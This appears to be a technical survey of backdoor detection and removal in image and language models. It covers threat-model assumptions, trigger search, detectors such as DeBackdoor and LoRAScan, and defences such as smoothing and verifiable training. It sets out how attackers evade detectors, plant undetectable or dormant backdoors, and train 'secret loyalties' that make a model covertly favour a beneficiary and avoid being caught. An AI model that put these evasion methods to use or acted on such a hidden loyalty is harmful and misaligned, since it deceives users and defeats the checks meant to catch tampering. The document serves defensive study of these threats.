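Every working backdoor detector assumes that some attacks won't happen. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger doesn't cover most of the image, and BAIT assumes that the payload has the same wording every time. A threat model that permits more attacks is closer to a downloader's real situation, where anything might have happened to the file, but it gives a detector fewer assumptions to rely on.

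### The trade-off

Let A be the set of attacks that a threat model permits, and m(D, a) the chance that detector D misses a backdoor planted by attack a. A detector that flags every model misses nothing, so consider only detectors that flag at most, say, 5% of clean models. The best guarantee anyone can offer against A is

V(A) = min over D of (max over a in A of m(D, a)),

which is the worst miss rate of the best detector. If a larger set B contains all of A, then V(B) ≥ V(A), because a detector for B has to catch everything in A as well as the new attacks. Giving the attacker more freedom may leave the guarantee unchanged or make it worse, but it can't improve it.

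Suppose a detector misses 2% of backdoors triggered by a patch and 95% of those triggered by slightly warping the image. Its worst-case miss rate is 2% if the threat model permits only patches, and 95% if it also permits warping. On a benchmark with nine patched models for every warped one, its average miss rate would be about 11%, but an attacker who knows about the gap and always chooses warping would evade detection 95% of the time.

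A threat model can also give the attacker so much freedom that even a detector that knows the attack fails. Suppose a share γ of N training examples is poisoned, and d is the total variation distance between honest and poisoned examples. Pichler and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns detectors that don't know the attack, but they also show that a detector that does know it has a risk of at least ½ − γNd/2. With 1,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and a distance of 0.01, the risk is at least 0.45. No detector can be guaranteed to work unless the threat model requires the attack to make some minimum difference.

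### Five common restrictions

Researchers usually restrict the attacker in one or more of five ways. The table lists these restrictions, from limits on the trigger to limits on what the attacker knows.

| Assumption | What it gives the defender | Attacks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is small | A search that can stop at short phrases or small patches | Long phrases, large patches, changes to the whole image |
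| The trigger is of a known type | A few settings to search instead of every possible input | Any type that the designers didn't list |
| The user knows the payload | A way to score each candidate trigger | Every other payload |
| The backdoor came in through poisoned data | A trigger rule that is simple enough to learn from examples | Edited weights, rigged random numbers, malicious compilers and chat templates |
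| The attacker doesn't know the detector | Test results that carry over to new models | Anyone who has read about the detector |

An assumption about an attacker is safer to rely on if the attacker would lose something by breaking it. Assuming a limit on trigger size is reasonable for physical triggers, because someone who has to put a sticker on a real stop sign can't cover the whole road scene. The assumption is less safe when the attacker sends image files to the model, since they can change every pixel without losing anything.

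An attacker can also easily change the type of trigger. *SCOUT* (2025) describes three attacks on healthcare models that use ordinary medical vocabulary as triggers. These attacks evade defences that look for odd language, as many text defences do. The paper's own detector catches them, but the paper leaves attackers who know about the detector to future work.

An attacker can't swap the payload so freely, because the payload is the purpose of the attack. The weakness of this assumption is that the user has to guess that purpose, as in the approach of Hughes and colleagues.

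An attacker's access determines whether they can do more than poison data. A stranger who posts web pages for a developer to collect can't edit the developer's weights, but the person who uploads the model can. Kaneko lists six routes by which a secret trigger rule could get into a backdoor. The proof that a defender can learn the rule covers two of them. One is the labels of poisoned data, and the other is a secret supplied when the model runs, such as a key in the system prompt, which the user can read. The proof also extends to poisoned preference data, the human ratings that developers use to fine-tune language models. One route it doesn't cover is a model that queries an outside service to check whether an input is a trigger, though a user could at least block the model's network access.

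### What each extra token costs

A limit on trigger length makes the biggest difference for text. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the user can test 1,000 candidate triggers a second.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | About 2 minutes |
| Two tokens | 1.6 × 10^10 | About 190 days |
| Three tokens | 2.1 × 10^15 | About 66,000 years |

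These times allow only one prompt per candidate. Hughes and colleagues tried each candidate on about 150 prompts to measure how often it worked. At that rate, testing all single tokens would take about five hours, and testing all pairs about 78 years. A thousand times as much computing power would reduce the time for pairs to four weeks, but the attacker could multiply that by 128,000 by adding a third token, which takes only a few keystrokes.

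A search guided by gradients needs far fewer tests. It starts with, say, five arbitrary tokens. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, roughly estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would help. This produces 640,000 estimates with about as much computation as a few tests. The program then tests some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tested 256 candidates a round for up to 300 rounds, a maximum of 76,800 tests, in a space of about 3.4 × 10^25 five-token strings.

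Gradients are only reliable for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one, so the program has to test its candidates. The search also works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If "Quartz" alone makes the payload slightly more likely, the search can find that word first and "ledger" later, but if nothing happens until the whole phrase is present, the gradients provide no useful information. Khilar cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, in which gradient searches on a language model had a recall of only about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

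Carelessly made backdoors are easier to find than the table suggests, because fragments of the trigger often work too, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger may also be a meaning or a situation, which can't be found by working through a list of strings. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes models criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and a question about what a "gigafactory" is can activate it without naming him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a user who searches token by token won't see it unless they already suspect who the target is. Many ordinary prompts will activate such a trigger, unlike a random string, but it is hard to notice that the answers have something in common.

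The attacker may not have to put the trigger in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a paper on "inductive backdoors", in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first. A scanner that gets a model to recite its poisoned examples would find only harmless-looking ones in this case. A scan of short strings might still find "1984" if the user tested for the right misbehaviour.

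*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a LessWrong post, goes further and considers a model trained to advance somebody's interests whenever it judges the moment is right. The trigger is the model's assessment of the context, including its chance of being caught, so there is no consistent pattern to search for. The post suggests listing possible beneficiaries instead, such as governments, companies and powerful individuals. This list is long but finite, unlike the list of possible triggers. Testing for each beneficiary would take much more work than testing for a trigger, though, because a user would have to examine the model's behaviour in many situations and tell systematic favouritism from noise.

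### DeBackdoor and its templates

DeBackdoor, an image-model detector that Popovic and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, states its assumptions unusually clearly. It places four restrictions on the defender, who

- has to judge the model before anyone uses it;
- has a few clean images but no training data;
- has one model, and can't train others for comparison;
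- can run the model but can't inspect its weights.

The attacker may control the architecture, the weights and the whole training process, and may plant the backdoor in any way. In the formal threat model, the attacker even supplies the clean images. The defender, however, knows a few general types of trigger. The trigger also has to work nearly all the time, because most attacks aim for a success rate of at least 95%.

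Each type of trigger has a template with adjustable settings. For a patch, these are its location, size, shape and pattern. For a blended trigger, they are the colour and strength of the change at each pixel. A warping trigger bends the image according to a coarse grid of control points. It changes different pixels in each picture but always uses the same grid of at most 72 numbers, so the detector searches for the grid.

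The search tries to maximise the attack success rate. With a small batch of 32 images, this rate moves in steps of about three percentage points, and most small improvements to a trigger don't flip any labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoother score. For each image x, let δ(x) be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average over the images of

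1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x))),

where λ controls how closely it follows the true success rate. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers its strongest rival's from 0.8 to 0.7. The label stays the same, so the success rate doesn't move, but with λ = 5 the image's score rises from 0.03 to 0.08. The search can tell that the change helped.

The paper gives 0.6 as the best value of λ. When δ is defined as a difference between probabilities, this value can't give a score above 0.65, yet the paper reports average scores above 0.99. The researchers may have calculated δ from the network's raw class scores instead of probabilities.

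Without access to the weights, the defender can't calculate gradients, so DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger, makes a small random change and keeps it if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from mediocre triggers that no single change would improve, but it does this less often as the 10,000 steps progress. Simulated annealing is proven to find the best solution if it runs for long enough, but there is no guarantee that 10,000 steps are enough.

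A patch search took about a minute per target class on one graphics processor. For backdoors that affect only one class, the search has to cover pairs of classes, which would take about 30 hours for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

| Trigger | Is there a template for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes | ROC-AUC of 1.0 on three data sets and 0.9 on handwritten digits |
| Blended over the image | Yes | 1.0 on all four data sets |
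| Warping | Yes | 1.0 on all three data sets |
| Faint noise that differs between images | Only approximately | 1.0 on all three data sets |
| A green meadow behind a ram | No | Caught every backdoored model, with no false alarms |

The patch and blended models came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used image models, and DeBackdoor outperformed all 39 entries. Its result on digits was weaker. Some of the planted patches were 10 by 10 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, so the search had to allow patches of that size, which are big enough to redraw the digit. In clean models, the search often found a patch that turned other digits into an 8. The trade-off is that a higher size limit lets the detector cover more attacks but also leads it to find working "triggers" in more clean models.

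A ROC-AUC of 1.0 is also less useful than it looks to someone checking a single model, because it only means that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. For the faint-noise attack, the backdoored models' average score was below the standard 95% threshold in four of six groups, and as low as 59% in one, while clean models averaged 10–16%. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a template only approximates the trigger. But a user with no other models for comparison and no knowledge of the attack wouldn't know when to do this.

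Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which looks for known kinds of threat, and acknowledge that it may miss a new kind until somebody adds a template for it. It caught some attacks without a matching template because planting a trigger tends to create others by accident. On three of the four contest data sets, the patches it found looked almost nothing like the attacker's but usually worked better. Accidental triggers probably explain how it caught the meadow attack.

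An attacker might be able to train these accidental triggers away. None of the eight attacks in the tests was designed to evade DeBackdoor. The search also depends on nearly correct triggers scoring slightly better than random guesses. If a backdoor responded only to an exact pattern, as in *ImpNet*, or to a valid cryptographic signature, every wrong guess would score equally badly.

### Attackers who know the detector

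Some researchers think a threat model should let the attacker know everything about the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For adversarial examples, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is useful only as a sanity check, because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". It adds that an attack designed for a particular defence should nearly always do better than one that ignores it, so similar results from the two suggest that the researchers didn't attack hard enough. *Lessons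 from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes much the same case about malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

The evidence from backdoor detection mostly supports this view. HTell and Khilar's method both did very well on ordinary backdoors and badly against attackers who knew how the methods worked. Khilar also tried three earlier rules for choosing which layers to examine, and broke each with a different attack that required few resources. Khilar concludes that if a rule relies on the size of the suspect model's weight changes, the attacker can adjust that size to evade it.

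An attacker with a copy of the detector may be able to evade it by trial and error alone. HTell missed about one backdoored model in 100. If those misses were random, the attacker could keep training backdoored models and checking them until one passed, which would take about 100 attempts on average, a feasible number for a small image classifier.

However, the attacker can't change a file once a user has downloaded it, so a detector invented later can still find the backdoor. For example, a better version of Khilar's method might use the traces that remained in single layers of the models trained to evade the original. An attacker also can't train against an unpublished detector, but other people can't check how well it works. If a detector is published, the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about it is the hardest of the five to defend.

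### Attackers who don't try very hard

The opposite view is that most attackers will do whatever is easiest, so even a limited detector is worth having. Simple backdoors are easy to plant. In a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly depended on the size of the model or its training data, though these backdoors had simple, low-stakes payloads. An attacker who can succeed with 250 documents has no reason to do anything more sophisticated unless somebody is checking for backdoors. The malicious files found on Hugging Face were also fairly crude, though crude attacks are the easiest to find.

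How much a detector hinders the attacker depends on what it measures. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to match a clean copy's internal activity, many of the backdoors failed to form. The training also needed roughly twice the computing power, because both models had to be in memory. Hiding from Haselhorst and colleagues' method also weakened the backdoor, but evading Khilar's formula or HTell hardly hindered the attacker.

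Khilar sees a similar pattern in earlier research. Attackers who have to constrain the model's behavior or internal activity tend to make it less capable, while those who only have to choose which weights to change lose almost no capability. If this holds generally, a detector based on internal activity would be a better deterrent than one based on weights, even if both detected ordinary backdoors equally well.

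The argument from laziness also depends on low-effort attacks being crude. This is becoming less true now that AI agents can edit weights directly, as in *TrojanMaxxing*. Once someone has published code for evading a detector, anyone else can use it with little effort.

### Attacks that aren't in the benchmarks

Hughes and colleagues doubt that current benchmarks, including their own, can settle this argument. They write in *ToxScreen* that their attacks are not the most concerning kind, because the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on a few tokens. Their LessWrong post adds that most of this research relies on unrealistically cheap fine-tuning.

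They still consider such models a useful baseline, since a detector that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. This seems right for most detectors but perhaps not all, because a trigger based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident than a random string. For example, other presidents' names activated the Joe Biden backdoor. Success on a simple backdoor is weaker evidence than failure, because it may depend on a side effect that a careful attacker would avoid.

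Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers an attacker who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and later uses the system to seize power. This attacker is very different from one who wants to insert advertisements. If seizing power is the main worry, a detector's score on planted phrases is weak evidence that it would catch the backdoor.

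It isn't clear how difficult such an attack would be. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a loyalty that holds across many situations probably takes much more poisoned data than a simple trigger does, so anyone who filters the training data would have a better chance of noticing it. A commenter strongly disagrees, pointing out that a large model already knows who the likely beneficiaries are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves, so a little training might be enough to connect these. The experiments on inductive backdoors are some evidence for the commenter's view, because the model in them filled in a trigger and a set of goals from what it already knew. But that model only had to play a film character when told the year, which is much simpler than pursuing somebody's interests without getting caught. The post accepts that how much harder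 a secret loyalty would be to train than a simple trigger is an open empirical question.

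## What can a user do when detection fails?

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to make it safe to use, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. Washing removes any germs and doesn't harm clean hands. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who helped prove in 2022 that backdoors can be undetectable, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory around it. Similar defenses for models work only under some assumption, often about the trigger or an earlier step, the things a downloader knows least about.

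### Adding noise to the input

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such method in the 2022 paper. The user makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. If an attacker has changed the last digits of a loan application, the noise is much larger than the change, so the average hardly moves. Researchers had already used this method, called randomised smoothing, against adversarial examples.

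If the noise has size σ, two inputs that are much closer together than σ will get nearly the same averaged answer, whatever the attacker did to the model. Averaging reduces accuracy somewhat, and the loss grows with σ. This loss is provably small if the correct answer changes only gradually as the input changes, and a user with labelled examples can measure the loss directly.

The user has to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, because the noise level σ must be much larger than that. An attacker who knows σ can use a bigger trigger. The signature backdoor needs every bit of the signature to be right, but it can still survive noise if the attacker stores the signature in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to repair damaged bits. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

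Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues go further and say that smoothing is not an effective defence against backdoors. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The seller could offer tax evaders a small change to their address that gets a return approved, and smoothing may prevent this by adding noise to the return. But the seller could also train the model to approve every return from a favoured person, and any similar return. Noisy copies of a fraudulent return from that person would then all be approved. The two papers are compatible, since smoothing stops a small change from altering the answer but can't correct an answer that was already wrong.

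### More training

A user could instead train the model a little more on clean data, but this won't necessarily disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of about the same size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change to that weight alone would affect the error. The attacker builds in enough redundancy that no single weight makes any difference, so every adjustment is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a network could store a number three times and always use the middle value, so that changing one copy has no effect.

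A careful attacker might not want to use this technique, because a network that learns nothing from further training is very odd, and anyone who tried to adapt it would notice immediately. The redundancy protects against changes to one weight at a time, so it may fail if a user first changes many weights at once. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their random-features backdoor could also be made to persist.

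Ordinary backdoors can also survive further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and others in which backdoors in language models persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) used 75 backdoored adapters (small sets of added weights) to compare seven defences that change a language model or how it generates text. Without a defence, triggered prompts produced the payload 97% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced this to 9% on average, while the other six defences, which included pruning and quantization, averaged 91%.

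The average for fine-tuning obscures a serious failure with one backdoor, which made a Llama 3 model comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the model's compliance rate fell from 86% to 52% with the trigger but rose from 3% to 52% without it, so the trigger no longer made a difference and the model was much less safe for everyone.

### Recomputing the answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take a different approach, based on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, ask P for x + u and y − u, and then ask P to add the two results, which cancels out u.

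All three questions are now effectively random, so P answers all of them correctly about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny, although the user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

To apply this to a suspect model, the user has to avoid running it directly on an input that the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same as a model from a clean source that the defender picks in advance, such as an honest training program. This must hold whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor, so the attacker has almost no influence over the result.

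The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with some labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow a simple enough rule. This second condition is the only security assumption, and an attacker can't break it by building a cleverer model because it depends on the task rather than the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three kinds of rule.

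One method applies when the inputs are yes-or-no values, written as +1 and −1, and the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of a few products of inputs, each with a substantial weight. Such functions are called "Fourier-heavy" and include small decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The user queries the suspect model to find the products that matter, then discards the model's weights for them and estimates new ones from independent examples. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs can't hide a product with a large weight, so the user ends up with an entire clean model.

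The second result applies when the model's answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. For each input, the user picks two other points on a line through it, so that each point by itself is random. The model's answers at those two points determine a line, which the user extends to the original input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

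But extending the line magnifies errors. With 1,000 inputs, a user can get answers accurate to within 1 unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit almost everywhere. Even then, the attacker can choose where the answer falls within that margin. A better version stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided that errors in the real-world labels are harmless noise. The third result extends the method to polynomials, where errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

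These guarantees are stronger than any available for detection, but they cover few of the models people download. Nobody has shown that the right label for a photograph, or the next word of a sentence, follows such a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day work on real models.

### TrojAI's repairs

TrojAI tested repairs on actual networks. Its evaluators measured success with a score called fidelity:

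fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before).

For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so a repair loses points only for damaging the model. Reese and colleagues report these results from a 2024 round on image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
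|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues also give the last score as 0.97, but 0.94 fits the other figures. If the models were nearly perfect beforehand, the backdoored ones would score 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, and the clean ones would score 0.98, for an average of 0.94.

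The two better methods, both from the research institute SRI, leave the backdoor in place and use a second network to monitor the model. This network compares the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 clean reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activity. SRI trained the network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored with patches, using examples of triggered images. An ordinary user has no such training data and doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch.

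How well the correction works also depends on the reference images. In a separate test, the attack success rate after correction was 18% with suitable images and 29% with images from a different domain. It was 26% when five of the 300 reference images contained triggers, so getting the images from the seller would be risky.

Other TrojAI teams tried to change the weights without knowing the trigger. A method called SEAM retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor, then restores that ability by training on a small, correctly labelled set. Another method replaces the last layer with a fixed random one and fine-tunes all the layers before it. Both methods need a small amount of clean data. Reese and colleagues say these methods can reduce the threat, but complete removal is still unsolved and a defender can't be certain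 that a repaired model is clean.

Removal is easier for a user who has some triggered examples. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) describes a method for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. The user fine-tunes the model on the triggered examples, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. A user who doesn't know the trigger has to reverse-engineer one first.

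### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because it may only be inactive. In the *Dormant Backdoor* attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the model is fine-tuned, so a user who tested the model with the correct trigger before then would conclude that it was safe.

That attacker designed the backdoor to reappear, but a repair could also leave something behind by accident. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Cybersecurity knowledge isn't a backdoor, and it may be harder to remove because it is spread across many facts. Still, the result suggests that a model can stop displaying something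 it hasn't lost.

A user who plans to fine-tune a repaired model should test it again afterwards, although without knowing the trigger, they will have the same difficulty detecting a backdoor as before.

### Judging one input at a time

Instead of judging or repairing the model, a user could check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game in which the models are functions that answer 0 or 1:

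1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f.
2. Chance selects an input x* to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger.
5. The defender has to say which of the two it is.

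When checking an input, the defender can read the whole model and run it on random inputs. Checking an input is easier than judging a model alone because, if there is an attack, the defender already has the trigger. In the signature backdoor, for example, nobody without the private key can find an input that sets it off, but an attacker who uses the backdoor has to send one. Christiano and colleagues compare checking inputs to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished with it.

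The game depends on the trigger being random. Suppose each available function answers 1 on a single special input and 0 on everything else. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the trigger the original function's special input and pick a different special input at random for the backdoored one. Whichever function the defender received, they would see one random special input and an unrelated random input to judge, so they could only guess. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so this assumption strongly favors the defender.

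A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions, but not otherwise. The VC dimension is a measure of how flexible the class is: the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

The defender can win by training substitutes for the suspect model. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect on about 200,000 random inputs and trains a new function on its outputs. This sample has at most a 20% chance of including an affected input, so the new function usually predicts the original model's output. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the suspect's output differs from the majority. The proof gives an error rate of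 about 1.5% in this example.

For large neural networks, this is more of an explanation than a practical defence. Their VC dimension is usually at least about as large as the number of weights, so a single substitute for a large language model could require billions of examples. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, because an attacker can disguise the circuit so well that even having the trigger doesn't help the defender.

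Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, and ordinary inputs rarely reach deep leaves if the tree isn't too big. The defender can reject any input that ends up unusually deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

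The same idea, looking for inputs that cause unusual internal activity, may not work on other models. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample by Thomas Read, a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. On that input, every part of the formula receives a combination of signals that is also common on random inputs, so a defender who checked the parts separately would see nothing unusual.

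### Screening prompts for an adapter

LoRAScan, the detector that Obidov and Guo published in August 2026, relies on unusual activity of this kind. It is for users who trust a language model but not an adapter they downloaded for it. The adapter connects to the model at many sites, and at each one it compresses the model's activity into a short list of numbers. The researchers found that triggers tend to make these numbers spike at a few tokens.

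For each site, let M be the largest activity at any token in the prompt and ā the average over all tokens. The score is

s = M × ln(1 + M/ā),

which is high when the activity is both strong and concentrated. If the average is 1, a peak of 3 scores 4.2 and a peak of 4.5 scores 7.7. Before using the adapter, the user runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of sites where the score varies least. LoRAScan then rejects any new prompt whose combined score at those sites is far above normal.

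On the 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. Its performance depended heavily on the choice of sites. With a random 5% of sites, it caught only 55% of triggered prompts, and with every site it caught 81%. Setup took about 12 seconds, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

Obidov and Guo set the threshold so that it would reject about one clean prompt in 1,000 if the scores followed a bell curve. The actual rate was 34 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 clean prompts a day would reject about 340 of them, even if it never received a trigger. This may be acceptable for a chatbot whose users can rephrase a question, but less so for an automated system.

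The method also assumes a clean base model and an adapter that hasn't been merged into it. Obidov and Guo argue that merging dilutes the signal. They mention that an attacker could train the adapter to avoid spikes, but they didn't test this. The attacker controls the adapter's training, so this would be an obvious thing to try.

### Steering without the trigger

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The user adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal activity while it runs. If a direction cancelled the backdoor, the user could apply it to every prompt without having to identify which prompts contain the trigger.

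Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion weights. They were thinking of "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with this word in their names. Most come from individuals, and all have altered weights, so a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among the other changes.

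One direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. In results published in November 2026, it worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but a downloader wouldn't have the trigger.

The experiment doesn't rule out that somebody could find a better direction without the trigger. A user could also try to expose the backdoor first and then build a direction from it. But *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark and found none that reliably exposed backdoors, although some could flag a poisoned model.

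Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A user who ran only such a test might accept a model that no longer writes properly.

### Proof of honest training

The remaining option is to make an earlier step trustworthy. A file signature only shows who published a model. With verifiable training, the trainer would create a cryptographic proof that a particular program, run on particular data, produced the weights. The user can check the proof with far less computation than the training took, and a trainer who cheated would almost certainly fail the check.

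Such a proof would rule out hand-edited weights and secret changes to the training code, but it would miss the random-features backdoor, which needs only rigged random numbers. To prevent that backdoor, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, the user would have to supply the random numbers or require a proof that the trainer drew them honestly. Alternatively, several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

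Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for models that are already expensive to train. Goldwasser and colleagues see a bigger problem in what the proof covers. It suits a customer who has chosen the data and the program and only needs somebody else's computers. Most people who download a model also rely on the developer to make those choices, and a proof that the developer followed them doesn't show that they were made honestly.

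If a developer published a model's training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, other people could search the data for poisoned examples and read the code. They would still need to confirm that these records came from the training run that produced the finished weights. They could try repeating the run, but that would cost about as much as the original, and small rounding differences between chips could prevent an exact match even if everyone were honest.

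Repeating only part of the training run takes less compute but is a much weaker check. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 intermediate versions of the model, and an auditor repeats ten randomly chosen stretches between consecutive versions. This takes about 1% of the compute of the full run, but an attacker who tampered with a single stretch has a 99% chance of escaping the check.

A user with a convincing proof, or verified records, of which program and data produced the weights is no longer in the strict end-user threat model. They are in much the same position as a trainer who collected data from strangers. They can search the data, train a reference model if they have the resources, and stop worrying about edited weights. But the data may still be poisoned, and the theorem of Pichler and colleagues also applies to people who have the training data.
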